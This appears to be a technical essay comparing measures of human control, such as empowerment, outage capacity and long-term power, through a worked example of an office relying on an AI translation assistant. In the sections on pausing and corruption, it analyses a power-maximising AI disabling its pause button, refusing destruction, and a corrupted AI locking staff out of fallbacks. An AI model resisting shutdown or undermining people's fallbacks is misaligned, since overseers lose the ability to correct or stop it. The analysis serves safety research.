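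A short horizon is better for valuing protection against outages than against withdrawals. A 5% yearly chance of withdrawal, spread over 250 working days, is a 0.02% chance on the next working day. If the office calculates one day ahead while A is still up, this adds 0.0002 × 8 = 0.0016 bits to the value of B. But a withdrawal would last 60 working days, so the office should expect to spend 1.2% of its days without A. Averaged over the whole year, B's protection against withdrawal is worth 0.012 × 8 = 0.096 bits, 60 times as much.

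### Plans made in advance and plans that adapt

Klyubin and colleagues' formula is *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses all its actions in advance and carries them out regardless of what happens. Du and colleagues use the same form. In a *closed-loop* version, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far.

Suppose the office has to allocate its jobs each day before it knows whether A is up. The highest-capacity plan is to give B all the jobs that B can do and send A only the other 768 kinds. This is the split use described earlier, with the split chosen by type of job. An outage then affects only the jobs sent to A. For two groups of actions whose outcomes never overlap, capacities C₁ and C₂ combine as log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂). Here C₁ is 8 bits for B, and C₂ is 0.99 × log₂ 768, or 9.49 bits, for A:

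log₂(2⁸ + 2^9.49) ≈ 9.93 bits

Adding B increases empowerment by 0.03 bits over A alone if the office must choose without checking first, and by 0.08 bits if it can check before choosing. Nearly two-thirds of the larger gain therefore comes from the ability to react.

Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most situations. In the office they differ by only 0.05 bits out of nearly 10, as expected, but that gap is large compared with the value of a fallback. More recent work has moved towards the closed-loop version. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts it as the more general starting point. Stas Tiomkin, Salge and Polani propose a feedback-aware measure in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025) and report that it works better in noisy and sometimes hostile conditions.

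Closed-loop capacity has its own weakness because it assumes the best possible reaction. The office scores 9.98 even if the staff always wait for A to come back and never open B. If the model lists manual translation among the staff's possible actions, the office also gets credit for a skill they may have lost years ago. Effective empowerment avoids this problem because it gives B no value when staff wait out every outage. But if it is measured only on ordinary days, when nobody has a reason to use B, it also gives B no value in an office that would switch to it as soon as A failed.

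### The AI's behaviour as part of the channel

What a person can achieve through an assistant depends on what the assistant does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how this enters the calculation. They start with the AI's *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each AI action in each state. They hold the policy fixed and average over the AI's actions:

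P(next state | state, human action) = sum, over AI actions, of P(AI action | state) × P(next state | state, human action, AI action)

The channel runs from the human's actions to later states, with the AI built into it. Empowerment is the most information that the human's behaviour can convey through this channel over a set number of steps. The measure is closed-loop because the human may respond to everything that has happened so far. It counts the whole path of states rather than only the last one. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths.

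The result of this calculation depends on the AI's policy. If A does every job the staff request, the office has 10 bits for a single job, with or without B. If A refuses everything, the office has 0 bits without B and 8 bits with it. A designer who considers only the first case will conclude that B is useless.

An assistant that used this measure to choose its own actions would probably calculate it from its own policy, and so assume that it will be there to help. The measure would then show no loss to the office if the staff let their account with B lapse or forgot how to translate by hand. Even without a hostile motive, the assistant might encourage this just because relying on A alone was slightly quicker.

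Withdrawal is harder to represent as part of the AI's policy, since a provider or a government makes that decision. A designer can instead add a state to the model of the world in which A stops responding. A fixed probability for that state would leave out the hazards that grow with dependence, so the probability needs to rise as more customers give up their alternatives.

### Objectives that count only the next step

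Myers and colleagues add up the person's influence over time:

total effective empowerment = expected sum, over steps t, of γᵗ × I(human action at t; future state)

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later steps matter. Ellis and colleagues use the same objective with γ set to 0, which leaves only the term for the current step. For a programmer, that term is the influence of the next *token* (a word or part of one) on the text that follows.

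They simplify it further to train a model. The influence of the next token can't exceed its entropy, so a token that is easy to predict has little influence. The training method therefore teaches the assistant to fill in code as long as a language model can easily predict it, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's.

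This is a sensible way to decide when an assistant should stop typing, but the objective contains no term for what the programmer will be able to do next month. A suggestion scores the same whether it saves the programmer from typing familiar code or keeps them from learning to write it. In an outage, the programmer would have to write the predictable code that the assistant normally handles.

Raising γ above zero would not fix this by itself, because Myers and colleagues calculate every term under the current behaviour of both the person and the assistant. The assistant is therefore present at every future step unless the model of the world includes its absence.

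The experiments don't fill this gap. For the larger tests and the training data, Ellis and colleagues replaced the human programmer with another language model, whose skills stayed the same however much help it received. In the study with people, each participant worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of the two assistants, and nobody had to carry on after losing one.

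## Measures of control that register the loss of a channel

Averaged over good days and bad, the rival assistant B is worth only 0.08 bits to the office, and a 6% improvement in A makes up for losing it. To register this loss, a measure has to treat bad days separately or give them much more weight than their frequency would, and the measures below do this in different ways. The office's figures are still based on the assumptions that A is down 1% of the time and that B and manual work are always available.

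### Deleting the dominant channel

The simplest method is to delete A from the model and calculate empowerment again. The office then has 0 bits if it has no fallback, 4 if it can work by hand and 8 if it has B. The calculation needs no failure rates, and repeating it for each channel can reveal single points of failure.

The manager needs both numbers, 10 bits with A and 8 without, because an office that had never bought A and relied on B would also have 8 bits after the deletion, but would be worse off on every normal day.

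If A and B run in the same data centre, deleting A leaves 8 bits, but deleting the data centre leaves 4 bits if the staff can work by hand and none if they can't. Someone using this method should therefore delete each shared supplier as well as each channel. The method also gives the same result for a three-hour outage and a permanent withdrawal, and it counts B in full even if the staff need a week to get it working.

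### A level guaranteed on most days

Engineers who design radio links have a similar problem, because a link that is usually good can be bad for a whole call. *Capacity Definitions for General Channels with Receiver Side Information* (Effros, Goldsmith and Liang, 2008) compares several ways to rate a channel whose condition is drawn at random and then stays fixed while a message is sent. Ordinary capacity requires every message to get through, so the worst possible condition determines it, however improbable. By this standard, an office with only A has a capacity of 0 bits.

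That is usually too pessimistic, so engineers choose a small probability *q* of failure that they will tolerate, and ask what rate they can guarantee the rest of the time. Many of them call this rate the *outage capacity*. Effros and colleagues call it "capacity versus outage" and use the other name for a long-run average:

long-run outage capacity = (1 − q) × guaranteed rate

In the office, the guaranteed rate is very sensitive to the tolerance *q*. If the manager tolerates failure on 0.5% of days, the office has 0 bits with A alone and 8 bits with A and B. If the manager tolerates 1%, it has 10 bits either way, and B looks worthless. But if the manager keeps the 1% tolerance and revises the estimate of A's downtime from 1% to 1.01%, the rates return to 0 bits without B and 8 with it. When the estimate includes withdrawal, A is unavailable on 2.2% of working days, and a 1% tolerance gives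 the same 0 and 8 bits.

The long-run average doesn't have this jump, but it gives B no value. Its highest value for the office is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 bits, with or without B, because the definition assumes that the receiver switches off during an outage. Effros and colleagues also define an *expected capacity*, which counts the part of a message that gets through in poor conditions. Its nearest counterpart in the office is the average of 9.98 bits.

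Under these definitions, a failure counts as an outage only if the receiver recognises it, since a receiver that knows a message is lost can ask for it again. Unnoticed errors fall under a different measure and can do more damage. The same distinction applies to AI assistants, so an office could use the guaranteed rate to plan for days when A is down, but not for days when A gives bad translations that nobody notices.

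### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham begin with goals instead of information. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person would have what they want. The AI makes no attempt to guess the person's actual goal. It goes through all the possible ones and, for each, uses a model of how the person would behave if they were pursuing it. The person's *capability* for a goal is roughly the chance that they would attain it, with a small deduction for delay:

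capability = 1 if the goal already holds, otherwise γ × expected capability at the next step

Here γ is a discount factor, and capability is zero if the world reaches its end without the goal being met. Adding up over goals gives the person's *individual power*, the form of goal-attainment power that applies to a single person at a single moment:

individual power = log₂(sum, over possible goals, of capability^ζ)

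Someone who can attain any of 1,024 goals for certain scores 10 bits, the same as their empowerment. The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1, which makes one certain goal count for more than two that each depend on a coin toss. Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of 2, partly for its symmetry. If chance picks one of 1,024 outcomes and the person has no influence, an exponent of 2 gives −10 bits, the negative of the score for someone who can choose freely.

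This measure can detect a fault that channel capacity misses. Suppose A started returning a German translation whenever the staff asked for French, and French whenever they asked for German. Their requests would still determine the result, so capacity would stay the same, but staff who asked for what they wanted would never get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that shuffling which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change how much an observer can learn about a person's goal, but can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. In their simulations of random environments that excluded such faults, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

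Because capability depends on a model of real behaviour, B adds to the office's power only if the modelled staff would switch to it and know how to use it. But individual power on its own barely registers a fallback. On a morning when nobody yet knows whether A is working, staff with A alone have a 99% chance at each of the 1,024 results. With an exponent of 2, and ignoring manual work and delay, that gives 9.971 bits. Adding B raises 256 of those chances to 100% and the total to 9.978 bits, a gain of less than 0.01 bits.

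### Why long-term power registers the loss

Heitzig and Potham build two more layers on top of individual power. The first combines the people affected into a single figure for each moment, and the second combines those figures over time and over chance:

present power = −log₂(sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

long-term power = −log₂ of the expected value of (sum, over times, of discount × 2^(−η × present power))^ρ

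The positive parameters ξ, η and ρ set the strength of the measure's penalties for inequality between people, for bad periods and for uncertainty. The discount gives later times less weight.

For one person and one future day, with all three parameters at 1, the formula becomes much simpler:

long-term power = −log₂(average of 1 / number of results within reach)

The average is over the days the office might face, and each day the staff know whether A is working. With A alone, the average is 0.99/1,024 + 0.01/1, or about 0.011, which gives 6.51 bits. The second term is divided by 1 because, under the rules, an office that can do nothing still has one goal, the present state of affairs, which is already attained. With B as well, the average is 0.99/1,024 + 0.01/256, or about 0.001, which gives 9.96 bits.

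The value of B therefore rises from 0.007 bits to about 3.4. The increase comes from averaging the reciprocals, because the reciprocal of 1 is 1,024 times the reciprocal of 1,024. The one bad day in a hundred supplies 91% of the total with A alone, but only 4% with both channels. The calculation also has to treat the day when A is down as a separate state, because mixing the good and bad days into a 99% chance of each result would make the gap disappear.

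| Measure, in bits | A only | A and manual work | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment if A never fails | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average empowerment | 9.90 | 9.94 | 9.98 |
| Individual power before the staff know whether A is up | 9.971 | 9.971 | 9.978 |
| Empowerment with A deleted | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Level guaranteed except with probability 0.5% | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Level guaranteed except with probability 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
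| Long-run outage capacity at the best threshold | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Long-term power, one day ahead | 6.51 | 9.30 | 9.96 |

Having a fallback matters much more than how good it is. In the last row, manual work alone recovers 2.8 of the lost bits, although it covers only one result in 64.

On this measure, improving A can't make up for having no fallback. Even if A could produce infinitely many results, an office with only A would have at most 6.64 bits one day ahead, because there would still be a 1% chance that it could do nothing. When the office averaged its bits instead, an A with 1,083 results was enough to replace B.

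This caution can go too far. Under the formula, an office that has only B, and can always use it, scores 8 bits, which is more than an office with only A, although the office would earn 60 units a day with B and an average of 99 with A. If η is one half instead of 1, A alone scores higher. The parameters express a judgement about how bad it is to be helpless for a day, which can't be derived mathematically.

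The same reasoning applies when one person loses and others gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who also had one bit, however large, can offset taking away someone's last bit. With ξ at 3, gains to seven such people would not be enough. An assistant that made most offices slightly faster but left one unable to work at all would therefore score badly.

### An AI that plans for its own failure

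The 3.4 bits appear only if the AI's model of the world includes days when A is down. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest two ways to make an AI allow for its own failure. They describe each in a short paragraph, without proofs or experiments.

One way to make a measure of control register the loss of a channel is to include a fixed chance at each step that the AI becomes *defunct*, meaning that it does nothing, either temporarily or for good. The designer adds this chance to whatever model the AI has learned, so the AI doesn't need to have seen a failure in its training data. This should discourage the AI from making people too dependent on it.

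Suppose A can either do every job itself, which puts 1,024 results within reach but lets the staff's account with B lapse, or sometimes send the staff to B, which keeps B ready but leaves only 1,000 results within reach on a normal day. If A assumes that it will never fail, it will do every job itself. If it maximises long-term power one day ahead, it will keep B ready whenever it estimates its chance of failure at more than about 0.0024%, or one in 42,500. An assistant that maximised the office's average number of bits would keep B ready only if the chance were above 0.43%.

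Heitzig and Potham want the AI's chance of becoming defunct at each step to be larger than 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is its discount factor. Since the AI looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ_r) steps, its expected time to failure should be shorter than its planning horizon. The office's 0.02% chance of withdrawal per working day satisfies this condition only if the AI plans more than about 20 years ahead. With a shorter horizon, the designer would have to assume a higher rate than the office's estimate, as a deliberate safety margin.

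*A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (2024) applies a similar idea to robotics. It describes a robot whose planning accounts for the chance that its motors and other moving parts will break. The model assumes that the robot can detect a failure, if only by trying a part and finding that nothing happens, and that a broken part never recovers. Both assumptions hold for an assistant that is withdrawn. They don't both hold for one that is down for an hour, because it recovers, or for one whose answers slowly get worse, because the decline may go undetected.

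The other proposal covers an AI that becomes corrupted and then works against people. The AI's model includes a corruption flag that has a small chance of switching on permanently at each step. Once the flag is on, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the modelled AI tries to make people as powerless as it can. While it is still uncorrupted, the AI should therefore avoid arrangements that a hostile version of itself could exploit.

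### When such an AI would let people pause it

An assistant that maximises human power won't always let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simplified case in which a person has *y* bits of power while the AI is running and *x* bits while it is paused. The AI can leave a pause button working or disable it. A working button gives the person one more bit, because they can now choose whether the AI runs, but the AI expects them to have it paused with probability *p* at any given step. For large *x* and *y*, their Proposition 10 implies that the AI leaves the button working if:

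p × γ_r × (y − x) < 1

With a working pause button, the person gains one bit all the time but loses y − x bits for the share *p* of the time that the AI is paused, where y is the number of bits the person has when the AI is running and x the number when it is paused. The more people lose during a pause, the less pausing the AI permits. In a numerical example with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI leaves the button working if *p* is below about one in eleven.

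That limit seems too generous. The formula for long-term power uses 2^(−bits), while the proof uses the number of bits itself raised to a negative power, which penalises a loss much less. If we put the original formula into the same proof, with ξ and η at 1, the condition becomes:

p × γ_r × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

In the example, *p* would then have to be below about 0.1%. Both versions give the same direction for the effect, and the table applies them to the office with a discount factor of 0.99. The simpler rule is only a rough guide here because the office's bit counts are not large.

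| What the office has while A is paused | Bits lost | Highest *p* by the simpler rule | Highest *p* by the formula for long-term power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Manual work | 6 | 17% | 1.6% |
| B | 2 | 51% | 34% |

A good fallback therefore makes pausing much more acceptable to this kind of AI. An AI that expects pauses also has a reason to keep the fallback in good condition, because the office will have to use it during them. But the AI can instead avoid pauses by disabling the button, and then it no longer has that reason.

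A button that destroys the AI is harder for it to accept, because the loss would be permanent, and in most cases it would disable the button. An earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a learning experiment in a small grid world and calls for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people. It also says the AI may sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such refusals are undesirable, because the AI would refuse only when doing so increases human power by this measure. A designer who wants people to be able to pause the AI in every case would have to guarantee that separately.

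People deciding whether to interrupt an AI system face the same calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical means to shut down an AI system and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching all make the system easier to interrupt. An office that loses 10 bits when it pauses A will hesitate to press the button even if A leaves the button working.

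### Keeping control when a channel turns hostile

Control engineers draw much the same distinction between machinery that stops and machinery that misbehaves. In July 2021 a software fault fired the thrusters of a newly docked module, Nauka, and the International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until the module ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) uses this incident to introduce *loss of control authority*, in which a part keeps its full strength but no longer responds to commands. Most earlier work on faults leaves out this type of failure and usually considers parts that jam or weaken.

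A target is *resiliently reachable* if, whatever the hijacked part does, the remaining parts can bring the system to the target. The controller's actions may depend on what the hijacked part has done so far, but not on what it will do next.

Suppose a cart on a straight track has two identical motors that can each push either way. If one fails, the other can still move the cart. If one is hijacked, it can cancel the other's push and keep the cart from moving. With a third motor, one can cancel the hijacked motor while the other drives. Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, prove a general version for machines that move only when their motors act and whose motors have limited energy. A machine that moves in *n* dimensions needs at least 2*n* + 1 motors to survive the hijacking of any one, but only *n* + 1 to survive the failure of any one. In three dimensions,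 that is seven motors instead of four.

Whether a spacecraft can tolerate losing control of a thruster depends on where its thrusters point as well as how many it has. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, 2023) simulates a spacecraft with five equally strong thrusters circling a satellite to inspect it. The spacecraft could still follow its planned path after losing control of one of the thrusters, because two others could together outweigh it. Each of the other four had only one thruster opposing it, which could cancel it but left too little thrust to steer with.

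In the office, a defunct A is like the dead motor, since the staff can still produce 256 results with B. A corrupted A is more dangerous if it can send email in the office's name and has the password for B. It could lock the staff out of B, leaving them the 16 results they can produce by hand, or it could send clients a contradictory version of every letter, which might leave them none. Like the cart, the office needs one way to stop A and another way to do the work. The staff can stop A by cancelling its access to email and passwords, but only if A can't prevent this.

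The comparison is limited because these results assume that sensors report in real time what the hijacked part is doing. The 2023 work relaxes this assumption by allowing for delays in the response. But an office may learn of a deliberate mistranslation only when a client complains months later, when it may be too late to counteract it.

A damaged system may still reach a target but take too long to be useful. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) therefore divides the shortest time an intact system needs to reach a target by the time the damaged system needs against the worst possible interference, and takes the lowest ratio over all targets. If A does a job in three days and B takes five, the ratio for that job is 0.6. B never finishes the 768 kinds of job that only A can do, so the ratio for the whole office is 0. A manager would learn more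 from the ratio for each kind of job.

### Whether the likelihood of loss is what matters

A target is resiliently reachable only if it can still be reached under every possible interference, however unlikely. Long-term power, by contrast, depends on how likely the loss of a channel is. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether freedom depends on how probable interference is or only on whether it is possible.

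Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if their options would survive a change in someone else's will. A slave with a kind master may never suffer interference, but is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that the slave is unfree. In Goldwater's account of the debate, however, they treat unfreedom as a matter of how likely interference is, which depends on the facts of each case. Pettit thinks this is a mistake because the connection between slavery and unfreedom is conceptual and doesn't depend on what the master will probably do.

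Carter and Kramer have a good reply to the charge that, on their view, a slave is free if the master is unlikely to interfere. A master may stay kind only as long as the slave is deferential. The slave can then speak freely or avoid punishment, but not both. A measure that counts combinations of options will register that loss. Similarly, the coding tool Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Using Claude and selling the company to OpenAI were each valuable options, but Windsurf apparently couldn't count on having both.

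The disagreement remains even when two providers are equally likely to withdraw. Suppose one could cut the office off tomorrow but doesn't want to, and the other is bound by a contract with a loophole. If each has a 1% chance of withdrawing, the office's long-term power is the same with either. For Pettit the first arrangement is worse, because the office has its service only as long as the provider pleases. On this view, a notice clause that courts will enforce adds to the office's freedom even if the provider would have given the same notice anyway. An accidental outage isn't domination, because nobody chose it.

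If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, however, almost nobody would be free. A landlord could lock the office out, and every other shop in town could refuse to sell it paper. Excluding such remote cases requires a way to separate them from real threats, and likelihood is the obvious one. Defenders of Pettit can answer that the law already restrains landlords, whereas much less restrains an AI provider.

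The two views agree on most decisions about fallbacks. B makes it less likely that the office will have nothing to work with, and it ensures that no single provider can cause that by changing its mind. The views differ when a provider has an excellent record and unlimited discretion, because an estimate based on the record alone would make a fallback look unnecessary. Even someone who cares only about likelihood should be cautious, since past good behaviour is weak evidence of what the provider will do under a new owner.

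### Guessed rates, shared causes and growing dependence

Any measure that uses probabilities needs a failure rate for A, and the office can only guess how often A will be withdrawn. Long-term power still works fairly well for deciding whether to keep B. If A is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the office has 8.98 bits one day ahead without B and 10.00 with it. If A is unavailable 5% of the time, the figures are 4.30 and 9.80. B adds anywhere from about one bit to more than five, so it is clearly worth keeping across this range.

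The guaranteed level is more sensitive to errors in the estimated downtime because it jumps. *Compound Outage Probability and Capacity of a Class of Fading MIMO Channels* (2011) calculates the rate that radio engineers could guarantee when they know only roughly how a link's quality varies, assuming the worst distribution within a certain distance of their estimate. If the uncertainty is small compared with the outage probability they tolerate, this rate is nearly the same as if the estimate were exact. The office could use the same method. If A's true downtime might be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, a manager who tolerates 1% should plan for 2% and count on 8 bits with B and none without it.

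A shared cause of outages that the model omits lowers long-term power more than average empowerment, because long-term power depends heavily on the worst state. If 10% of A's outages also stop B, the office's long-term power falls from 9.96 bits to 8.96. If half of them do, it falls to 7.38, while average empowerment drops by only 0.04 bits. An AI that believed A and B were independent would therefore greatly overstate the office's safety. Manual work adds 2.2 bits to long-term power when half the outages are shared, though it added nothing when B always worked.

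The AI's model of itself may also be wrong in a convenient direction. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training the model, or in choosing the set of goals, could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective by itself. They propose monitoring users' power by using records to compare how often people get what they were trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. If A never failed during a year, that year's records would show the office doing very well, whether or not it had a fallback.

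The hedge against becoming defunct also uses a fixed rate, so it leaves out the hazards that grow with dependence. If A's unavailability rises to 2% because its customers have given up their alternatives, an office with only A has 5.58 bits one day ahead instead of 6.51. One office can't change that rate, but an assistant that advises millions of offices can, because it may give them all the same advice. Present power adds up the situations of everyone affected, so an AI with this objective could account for the risk that each customer who drops a fallback creates for the others. Nobody yet has the data to estimate the size of that risk.
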